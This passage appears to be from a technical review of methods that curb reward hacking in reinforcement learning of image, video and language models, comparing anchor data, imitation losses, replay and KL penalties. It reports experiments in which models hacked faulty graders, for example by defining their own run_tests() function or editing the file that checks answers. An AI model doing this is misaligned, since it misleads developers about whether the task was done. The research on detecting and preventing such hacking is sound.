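The main reward was VideoAlign, a vision-language model's average score for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. A second set of runs used VBench, an average of five automatic measures. The two baselines were FlowGRPO, which has the usual KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which has no penalty and starts all its samples for a prompt from the same noise. To detect hacking, fifteen people compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them.

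After 256 training iterations, the voters preferred DDRL's video to the original model's in 32% of comparisons and the original's in 16%, with ties in the rest. In the baseline runs, one with DanceGRPO and two with FlowGRPO, voters preferred the original model's video in 32% to 84% of comparisons and the trained model's in at most 8%, even though the trained models had higher rewards.

To give the baselines a better chance, Ye and colleagues then used over 15% of their computing budget to tune them, halved the length of training and averaged the model's weights over time. The table shows each method's VideoAlign reward and, in brackets, how many percentage points it trailed DDRL by in the votes.

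| Model and task | Before RL | DanceGRPO | FlowGRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, text to video | 0.408 (−22.9) | 0.715 (−10.5) | 0.408 (−6.7) | 0.604 |
| 2 billion, image to video | 0.079 (−4.2) | 0.254 (−6.4) | 0.069 (−13.0) | 0.177 |
| 14 billion, text to video | 0.359 (−8.4) | 0.494 (−4.9) | 0.476 (−6.7) | 0.555 |
| 14 billion, image to video | 0.058 (−12.5) | 0.160 (−5.9) | 0.128 (−11.6) | 0.134 |

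DDRL won all 24 comparisons, counting the VBench runs. The team collected about 9,600 votes, roughly 400 per comparison. If half were ties, each margin has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the overall pattern is clear even though several individual wins are uncertain. Half of the voters had co-written the paper. They voted blind, but someone who had spent months with these models might recognise a method's style.

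The paper's claim that only DDRL improved rewards in a way voters liked is too strong for these shorter runs. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO trailed DDRL by less than the original model did, so voters would probably have preferred DanceGRPO to the original too. The clear evidence of harmful hacking comes from the longer runs.

The component scores show how DanceGRPO got its higher reward. On text-to-video with the smaller model, its visual quality score rose from −0.01 to 0.49, while its score for matching the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised all three component scores. When Ye and colleagues trained DDRL for twice as long, its reward rose slightly, to 0.627, and voters did not find the videos worse.

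The anchor videos came from the same distribution as the test prompts, so anyone copying the method is unlikely to get better coverage. The diffusion loss on the data was also a useful warning sign, because the model's outputs were mostly hacked when the loss had risen by more than 10%.

### The same method with synthetic images

Real footage may not be what made the difference. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, to draw legible text, with a text-recognition score as the reward. The anchor data were images that the same model had made before RL. Many of them had misspelt text, but they recorded what the model's backgrounds and style normally looked like. The team chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy:

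| Training | Text accuracy | ImageReward (not used in training) | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.566 | 1.13 | not compared |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| FlowGRPO, with KL penalty | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL, synthetic anchor | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

The baselines had learned to produce simplified pictures with large captions in the middle. DDRL scored about two points lower on text accuracy but kept the original model's realism. Scores from ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, are consistent with the votes.

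FlowGRPO's reference model and DDRL's synthetic dataset both represent the same original model, so human knowledge in the data can't explain the gap between the two methods. The gap more likely arises because DDRL measures drift on the original model's outputs, while FlowGRPO measures it on the policy's. Ye and colleagues did not compare real and synthetic anchors on the same task, so we don't know whether real videos would have added anything.

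### An imitation loss as protection against the worst plausible reward

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) instead derives the imitation loss from uncertainty about the reward. Many reward models can fit a finite set of preference judgements about equally well and still score responses outside that set differently. A cautious developer would want a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these models.

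Let L_D(r) be the loss of a candidate reward model r on the preference pairs. It is low when r scores the preferred responses above the rejected ones. The cautious policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)$$

where y comes from the policy and y₀ from a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The adversary picks a reward model that makes the policy look bad next to the baseline, but pays a price for contradicting the data. A larger η makes the adversary care less about that price.

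1. Under some technical conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped. For any fixed r, the best policy is then the familiar one, π_r = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z_r, and its penalised reward is β log Z_r.
2. What remains is to choose the r that minimises η 𝔼[β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L_D(r).
3. Rearranging the formula for π_r gives r(x, y₀) = β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) + β log Z_r(x). Substituting this into step 2 cancels β log Z_r and leaves −β log π_r(y₀|x), plus a constant.
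4. Each reward model now appears only through its best policy, so we can train the policy directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \ \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]+L_D\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

The first term is an imitation loss with weight γ = ηβ. The second is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

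A small example shows the effect of adding an imitation loss to DPO. Suppose the dataset's only judgement is that response a is better than response b, and a third response, c, is worse than both but appears in no pair. DPO pushes the probability of b to zero but doesn't constrain how the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that gives c half the time still minimizes the DPO loss. Adding the imitation loss on a moves all the probability to a.

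### What the data must cover

The guarantee for RPO depends on the dataset covering the policy that we would like to match. Write Δ_r for the difference that reward model r sees between two responses to a prompt, and Δ* for the true difference. The coverage coefficient of a target policy π is

$$C_\pi=\sup_r\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y_0\sim\text{baseline}}\left[\Delta^*(y,y_0)-\Delta_r(y,y_0)\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim D}\left[\left(\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y')\right)^2\right]}}$$

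(or zero if this is negative). C_π must be finite, which means that a reward model that is nearly right on the pairs in the dataset must also be nearly right when it compares the target policy with the baseline. If the dataset has no responses like the target policy's, a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still be badly wrong about that policy, which makes C_π infinite.

With N preference pairs, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the target policy's by at most an amount that grows with C_π² and shrinks as 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. The data need to cover good responses but not bad ones, which helps because nobody can list every hack in advance. For prompts from a new distribution, the bound grows with the largest ratio of a prompt's new probability to its old one, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of prompts that the training set lacks.

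The bound is more useful for identifying what matters than as a number to plan with, because it contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where R is the range of the reward. For a range of 5, that factor alone is about 22,000.

RPO trains offline on a fixed set of preference pairs. The model never samples its own responses during training, so it can't discover an exploit and reinforce it as an on-policy run can. RPO's derivation also doesn't carry over directly to on-policy RL, because its pessimistic reward model changes along with the policy, whereas most RL runs freeze the reward model first. Adding an imitation loss to such a run doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes and only discourages the policy from exploiting them.

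The experiments don't measure hacking in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one on UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 rated them. Under DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell steadily during training. The imitation loss reduced that fall, as expected, since it trains the model to produce those responses. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie.

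### Aiming for the reward that people earned

An imitation loss leaves the reward alone and adds something beside it. Rita and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), scores the policy's response y and a demonstration y_d with the same reward model, then penalises the difference:

$$R_{\mathrm{CfD}}(x,y)=-\left(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\right)^2$$

If the reward model gives the demonstration a score of 4, a response that also scores 4 gets a reward of 0, and a response that scores 3 or 5 gets −1. The policy gains nothing by raising the score above the human level, where the reward model is least reliable.

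The film-review experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward and human reviews from IMDB as the demonstrations. Each prompt was the first ten tokens of a review. A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model judged whether each review was positive and whether it seemed human-written.

| Training | Average reward | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
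| Before training | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| SFT on the human reviews | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| RL, no penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| RL, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| RL, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

RCfD removed most of the hacking while keeping nearly all of the gain in positive reviews. The KL penalty did too, and with a β of 0.1 it did slightly better on both measures. RCfD's advantage is that it didn't require a search for the right β, because its target comes from the data. The effect of a particular β is hard to predict before training.

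The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and an open reward model trained on human preferences. Each demonstration was whichever of two generated summaries annotators had preferred, so people had selected the demonstrations but not necessarily written them.

| Training | Average reward | Length in tokens | Judged good | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 80% |
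| SFT on the demonstrations | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 50% |
| RL, no penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 98% |
| RL, KL penalty with β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 99% | 96% |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 97% |
| RCfD with a length target | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 96% |

Unpenalised RL did not collapse here, which Rita and colleagues tentatively credit to a good reward model. RCfD therefore had little hacking to prevent. It kept the reward about 1.5 points lower, and the judge rated its summaries no higher. The judge's ratings are weak evidence, though, because it rated machine summaries as more human than the summaries annotators preferred.

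A more basic limitation is that different responses can earn the same reward. RCfD matched the demonstrations' reward almost exactly, but the length column shows that its summaries were more than three times as long. Rita and colleagues fixed this by making length a second reward with its own target from the data, which works when the developer already knows what has gone wrong.

In another experiment, a Llama 2 model received rewards for writing Wikipedia text to which a frozen copy of itself assigned high probability. Plain RL produced endless repetition, with an average log-probability per token of −0.19, compared with −1.95 for human text. RCfD's text averaged −1.94, but the judge classified only 33% of its articles as human-written, compared with 73% of the real ones.

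RCfD gives a policy no incentive to score higher than the demonstrations on the reward model. When a prompt has several demonstrations, the squared penalty pushes the policy toward their average score. This suits tasks that people already do well and where the score is easy to game. It is a poor fit for competition mathematics or difficult programming, where developers use RL to go beyond the solutions they have. RCfD also needs a demonstration for every training prompt.

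### Allowing only the directions that clean data taught

Deng and colleagues use fixed data once, before RL, and then put it away. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, begins with a small number of supervised steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, they take the total change from those steps and apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks the change into separate directions in order of size. They keep the K largest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. During RL, they replace each gradient G with

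$$G'=U\,\Lambda\,U^\top G$$

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives larger directions more weight. With K = 1, each matrix can change its output along just one line.

The idea came from comparing two RL runs, one clean and one that had learned to hack. In the clean run, the main direction of change at step 20 had an average similarity of around 0.8 out of 1 to the one at step 80. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

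The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward was the score with the loophole available, and the true reward was the score on held-out problems without it. Every run also had a small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

| Training | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
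| Penalty on gradient size | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The differences are large, and the restriction didn't lower the peak. The gradient penalty only delayed the collapse here, although it had been the most consistent remedy in an earlier comparison with learned reward models.

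However, the cut-off makes the two looser versions look better than they would in a longer run. The batch settings imply about 95 training steps per pass, so two passes end near step 190. Deng and colleagues report that the versions with K = 5 and K = 10 stayed free of hacking until step 200. Only the version with K = 1 avoided saturating the proxy reward for the full 400 steps, so the looser settings that allowed more learning also eventually allowed hacking.

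This preliminary workshop paper covers one small model and one kind of loophole. It describes the supervised data as clean rather than as human-written, so the experiment tests whether loophole-free examples point RL in a safe direction. They might not if a hack, such as writing longer answers, uses the same directions as honest work.

### Penalising drift under a different prompt

A final approach applies the anchor in another context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a behaviour learned under one system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a user's request) often spreads to others. They suggest that a model has a default persona, the one it shows without a system prompt, which influences its behaviour under every system prompt. If so, protecting the default persona should limit this spread.

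Their regulariser trains the policy with RL under one system prompt, s, and penalises drift from the initial model π₀ when the system prompt is absent, written ∅:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta;s)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x,y)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\varnothing,x,y)\big)\Big]$$

No human dataset is involved. The anchor is the frozen model's own behaviour, and the policy supplies the samples.

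Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. A solution earned full marks if it passed the real tests or if it defined its own test function, run_tests(), that ran without an error. They counted a response as a hack if it defined such a function and its solution was wrong. They evaluated each model under four system prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking. The figures are averages over three runs, and those in the last two columns are also averaged over the four prompts.

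| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, all prompts | Hacking, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.0% | 0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty, 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| Penalty without the system prompt, 0.05 | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.2% | 0.05% |

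Inoculation prompting means training under a prompt that openly permits the hack, in the hope that the model won't hack without permission. The plain GRPO model still hacked 53.6% of the time under the prompt that forbade hacking.

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated hacking, but mostly by stopping the policy from learning, so accuracy barely improved on the untrained model's. Applying the penalty at the same weight without the system prompt stopped the hacking and kept the accuracy gain. A weight of 0.01 was enough to hold hacking to 0.7% or less under the ordinary prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

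This complicates Ye and colleagues' diagnosis, because both penalties in Zhao and colleagues' comparison use the policy's own samples, and both stopped this hack. The penalties differed in the context in which they measured drift, which is closer to Luo and colleagues' point about old prompts. An exploit in code is also easy to detect as unusual with a reference model, since the initial model never used it, but strange partly denoised videos may be harder to detect this way.

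Zhao and colleagues suspect that a penalty under one prompt stops hacking under another because it keeps the exploit rare enough early on that RL seldom samples and reinforces it. A supervised version of the experiment fits this explanation. They trained the model directly on examples of hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and mixed in a fixed set of responses that the initial model had written without a system prompt. Hacking fell from 69.5% to 9.2% under other prompts but rose from 69.0% to 85.1% under the training prompt. When the training data contain examples of the hack, an anchor reduces hacking in the contexts it covers but can fail to reduce it in the training context.

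### Repairing the reward during the run

All of these methods leave the reward model's errors in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces Dynalize, in which a language model reads samples during training and writes new penalties for tricks that the reward model seems to favour. In clinical counselling, training with Dynalize ended with a benchmark score of 3.80, against 3.37 with the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that targeted the known tricks did not prevent hacking, because the policy mostly found different ones.

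*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty to only about 10% of an image generator's samples. It picks those whose reward looks least trustworthy, judged by how much higher the reward ranks them than two other reward models do.

### Less hacking at equal true performance

The programming experiment comes closest to a fair test, although the study had no anchor dataset during RL. Zhao and colleagues' penalty matched plain GRPO's accuracy, at about 44%, and reduced hacking from 50% to nearly zero. The drop in hacking is far too large to be noise. The accuracy figures are noisy, since there were only 150 test problems and GRPO's results under the training prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs.

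The advantage of Deng and colleagues' method shrinks when ordinary RL is stopped early. Ordinary RL peaked at a true reward of 0.505 and their method at 0.541, so anyone able to measure the true reward could have kept the best ordinary RL checkpoint and scored only 0.036 lower. On film reviews, RCfD did no better than a tuned KL penalty.

The best evidence on real data comes from the video votes. In three of the VBench comparisons, DDRL and DanceGRPO finished with rewards within 0.003 of each other, and voters preferred DDRL by 8.0, 3.1 and 4.2 points. The two smaller margins are within about one standard error of zero. The image experiment shows a larger benefit, 22 points over the KL penalty at similar text accuracy, but it used synthetic data as the anchor.

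None of these studies compared human and machine-written anchors of the same size on the same task. They give good reason to think that an anchor can reduce hacking while the model still learns what RL is meant to teach, but there is little evidence so far that people must write the anchor. A developer without suitable human data could reasonably start by using samples from the model before RL as the anchor, provided that the model's existing behavior is worth keeping.

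## Replaying the model's own successes instead of human data

Replaying the policy's own successes can preserve what the model learns during RL, which samples drawn before RL cannot do. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, this replay greatly reduced forgetting on the training task. But the reward determines which responses count as successes, so a flawed reward can fill the replay buffer with responses that exploit its flaws.

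### An imitation loss on data the policy wrote

*Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) set out the basic method for RL agents in general. The agent keeps a buffer of its past actions and imitates those whose eventual reward exceeded its current estimate. It stops imitating an action once its estimate rises to the reward that action earned.

Shen and colleagues use a simpler version for language models. They add to the GRPO objective the average log-probability per token of stored correct responses:

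$$J(\theta)=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\nu}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_\ell\mid x,y_{<\ell})\right]$$

Here ν is the distribution from which the trainer draws stored responses. The added term is an ordinary imitation loss on the policy's past successes, so it strongly penalises the policy for becoming unlikely to produce a solution it once found.

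Whether replay preserves old skills depends partly on the age of the stored responses. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a replay method for language-model agents in which the buffer fills up every two or three training steps. Responses this recent can help the policy learn from rare successes, but they do little to preserve a skill from a thousand steps earlier.

### The same successes in a different order

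GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses that all pass or all fail. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight responses contain at least one success. If its success rate falls to 2%, only 15% do. The problems the policy learns from therefore change as the policy changes, even when the developer draws prompts from a fixed list. Shen and colleagues call the resulting loss of skills endogenous forgetting.

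To isolate this effect, they collected every response with a positive advantage from GRPO runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. They then ran SFT on those responses twice from the original model, once in the order RL had produced them and once shuffled. The responses and training settings were identical, so only the order could explain a difference.

Shuffling reduced unrecovered loss (the average fall from the policy's best performance on each prompt) by 1.8 to 8.1 points in all six combinations of model and task. In five of the six, it also raised pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The largest reduction in unrecovered loss was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, where pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, rose from 53.2% to 57.0%.

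The original order produced higher attained gains than shuffling in every case. On the logic puzzles, this extra learning outweighed the forgetting, and pass@1 was 51.0%, compared with 47.9% after shuffling.

A live RL run can't shuffle its data because the later successes don't exist yet, so Shen and colleagues went back to the ordered data and added an equal number of earlier successes to each batch. In all six cases, unrecovered loss fell and pass@64 rose, but pass@1 rose in three and fell in three. The comparison is slightly biased towards replay because replay doubled the number of examples per step.

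### Which successes to replay

A buffer naturally fills with answers to easy problems, which need the least protection. Shen and colleagues correct for this by choosing a prompt q with probability

$$\nu(q)\propto\big(1-\tilde p(q)\big)\,c(q)$$

where p̃ is the policy's success rate the last time RL sampled the prompt. A problem that the policy solved in two of eight attempts gets a priority of 0.75, six times that of one it solved in seven of eight. The factor c prevents constant repetition. It drops to zero when the trainer replays a prompt and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the training data. Having chosen a prompt, the trainer picks one of its stored successes at random.

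The success rates can be out of date, because measuring them afresh would require new responses to every stored prompt.

### Results in on-policy RL

Shen and colleagues used this buffer, with a weight γ of 0.1, to compare GRPO with and without replay for the same number of gradient steps. The figures are percentages, except unrecovered loss, which is in percentage points.

| Task and model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, replay | pass@64, before RL | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, replay | Unrecovered loss, GRPO | Unrecovered loss, replay |
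|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Maths, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
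| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, replay cut unrecovered loss by 13 points but raised pass@1 by only 6.9, because it also lowered the attained gain by 6.1 points. Replay lowered this gain in all six maths and coding runs. For the Llama model, the two effects almost cancelled on maths, and pass@1 fell slightly on coding.

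Replay did much more for the range of problems the models could solve. GRPO narrowed this range on maths and coding. Replay reversed most of the narrowing, but pass@64 still ended slightly below its value before RL in every case. Replay would therefore help a developer who samples many answers and picks the best more than one whose users see a single answer.

The largest improvement came on Cryptarithm, the letter-for-digit arithmetic puzzles. Without replay, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the policy solved about a third of the puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never. The share of training puzzles with any learning signal had fallen to zero. Replay brought back solutions that the policy no longer sampled, so RL had something to reinforce again. Unrecovered loss was higher with replay only because the policy had learned much more and so could lose more.

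Storing only rewards was less effective than replaying successful responses. Shen and colleagues calculated advantages against each prompt's past rewards, so that a group of failures still produced an update if the policy had previously succeeded on that prompt. On coding, this improved pass@1 over plain GRPO but left more unrecovered loss and a lower pass@64 than replay. The method discourages current failures but doesn't give the policy a correct response to learn from once it has stopped producing one.

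All of these experiments used a fixed answer checker and data written by the policy. They measured accuracy and forgetting on the training task, but not reward hacking or changes in unrelated abilities, which a buffer of maths solutions would do little to protect.

### KL penalties at high learning rates

Shen and colleagues also trained on maths at learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. Plain GRPO collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above. Adding a KL penalty did not consistently prevent this, while runs with replay stayed stable and kept improving. Even at half the learning rate, the run with the KL penalty learned less and forgot more than the run with replay.

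A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the model from before RL, so it can't preserve a solution that the policy has just learned during RL. It also penalizes changes anywhere in the distribution of responses, including those that make wrong answers less likely, whereas replay only raises the probability of particular correct answers.

In a separate comparison, Shen and colleagues tested KL penalties with β values of 0.001 and 0.01. On maths, both values reduced learning and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. These results favour replay for retaining skills learned during RL. Replay may not be the better choice for controlling a reward hack, which a KL penalty did in Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment.

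### Rehearsing situations that the policy no longer visits

During RL, a policy can also forget a skill before it reaches the situations that require it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two video games and a simulated robot task. The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall, in that order. The initial policy could already do the last two. It forgot them while learning to hammer, and ended up no better than a policy trained from scratch.

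They compared four remedies:

- **Imitation on stored states** records situations from the old policy's training and penalises the KL from the old policy's choices to the new policy's.
- **Kickstarting** applies the same penalty in the situations that the new policy visits.
- **Elastic weight consolidation** uses no examples during RL. It penalises changes to the parameters θ that mattered most to the old policy, by adding $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$ to the loss, where θ* are the old parameters and F estimates their importance.
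- **Episodic memory** keeps old experience in the buffer from which the RL algorithm learns. This only works with algorithms that can learn from old data, which excludes PPO.

| Remedy | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on stored states | second best | best | best, completing all four stages 80% of the time |
| Kickstarting | best, over 10,000 points | failed | failed |
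| Weight penalty | declined after some training | learned faster than plain fine-tuning | third best |
| Episodic memory | not applicable | not applicable | second best |

In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, the old policy was competent only in the later stages. Kickstarting failed because it also trained the new policy to copy the old one's meaningless choices in the early stages. Imitation on stored states let the new policy learn the early stages while still training it on the later ones.

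NetHack, a dungeon game, was different because the old policy had trained on the whole game, where it scored about 5,000 points. Kickstarting doubled this score. But it still had trouble preserving the ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, because the policy rarely got that far early in training, whereas imitation kept training the policy on the puzzle.

The result supports Luo and colleagues' argument that a penalty must measure drift where the forgetting occurs. Long agent tasks could have the same problem if the policy seldom reaches their later steps. A fixed set of examples from those steps, whether written by humans or by a model, would then protect skills that a KL penalty on the policy's own samples would miss.

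The NetHack experiment used no human data. The initial policy had learned by imitating 115 billion steps played by a rule-based program, and the setting's name, "Human Monk", refers to the game character. Wołczyk and colleagues measured performance on the target task, not reward hacking, and they warn that all of these remedies can hold a policy back if the original policy was poor.

### Distilling from an earlier checkpoint

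Another way to recover lost behaviour is to have an earlier version of the model score the policy's responses token by token, as in the final stage of GLM-5's training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this with mixing in a fixed dataset.

The AI lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them and tracked the model's score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following. As an anchor, it mixed in answers that the original Qwen3-8B had written to prompts from Tulu 3, a broad set of chat requests.

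| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of it, even 100%, fully preserved the original score. The lab also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered answers, and instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it shifts the model a little, and the fixed answers then no longer match the model's new distribution.

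This is a concern for replay too, since training on data it wrote itself can still harm a model. The effect probably matters less when replay has a small weight and RL keeps correcting the policy.

Distillation recovered nearly all of the lost instruction following without losing knowledge of the documents. But the forgetting came from fine-tuning on documents, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method repairs damage from RL.

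Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the policy's response. That is reasonable when matching the teacher is the only goal, but Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher example shows that it can fail when the policy also pursues another reward. And if the earlier checkpoint used as the teacher had already learned to hack, distilling from it would teach the policy the hack again. Developers should therefore measure the true reward during training, so that they can choose a checkpoint from before it began to fall.

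### When a stored success is a hack

Replay has the same weakness in a stronger form, because the proxy reward itself selects the data. Suppose a pass-or-fail verifier accepts both a good answer, A, and a hack, B. Human data without B would eliminate the hack at any positive weight, as in the earlier three-response example. But if the anchor is a replay buffer in which 90% of the stored successes are A and 10% are B, the formula from that example gives

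$$\pi(A)=\frac{0.9\,\gamma}{\mu-1},\qquad \pi(B)=\frac{0.1\,\gamma}{\mu-1},\qquad \mu=1+\gamma$$

so the optimal policy hacks 10% of the time, whatever the weight. Repairing the verifier halfway through the run would not completely solve the problem. With γ at 0.1, the optimum would still include the hack about 0.9% of the time until someone removed the stored hacks.

Replaying hard problems more often can increase the share of replayed successes that are false. Suppose 1% of responses to every prompt are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then about 2% of stored successes are false on a problem that the policy solves correctly half the time, compared with half on a problem that it solves correctly 1% of the time. Shen and colleagues' priority rule would replay the harder problem twice as often as the easier one.

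*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how much such contamination matters. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also edit the file that tested the answer. The proxy reward was for passing the test, and the true reward was for solving the original problem. For SFT, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept every one that passed. Around 1.2% of those were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes produced when it couldn't find a solution.

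Two of eight models learned to hack when trained with RL alone. The other six then received SFT on the filtered solutions before RL. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak and in over 96% in the final evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking through RL alone changed the target number.

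More contamination generally made hacking start sooner. In datasets of 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the clean solutions with hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination and between 45% and 52% with 10% or 20%. A small Llama model reached about 80% at all three levels, but took longer at 5%.

This was not a test of replay, because another model wrote the solutions and training on them ended before RL began. But a replay buffer also keeps whatever passes the proxy, and the model trains on those responses throughout the run.

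Fixed checkers can fail in other ways too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes a study in which 88% of the wrong answers that a judge accepted were empty. Training collapsed in five of that study's ten maths runs. In another study, the proxy and true rewards began to diverge at about step 250, even though the verifier was a deterministic logic checker.

Replay can also fail when the reward is accurate. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) gives the example of two slot machines with slightly different odds. If one pays out 50% of the time and the other 55%, and the agent has tried both equally, 48% of its stored wins come from the worse machine, so imitating those wins only slightly favors the better one.

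### Information from outside the loop

Errors in human data come from a different source. People take shortcuts too, but they usually write without knowing which mistakes a particular scorer will reward. Their examples can therefore provide evidence against a hack in a way that no response selected by that scorer could.

Research on models that repeatedly retrain on their own outputs makes the difference clearer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which a model generates several candidates, a reward r determines which is likeliest to be selected, and the next model trains on the selections. With a very large number of candidates, the model after t rounds is

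$$p_t(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

This is the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, so each round weakens the pull towards the original model. In the three-response example, the model would produce the hack almost every time within ten rounds.

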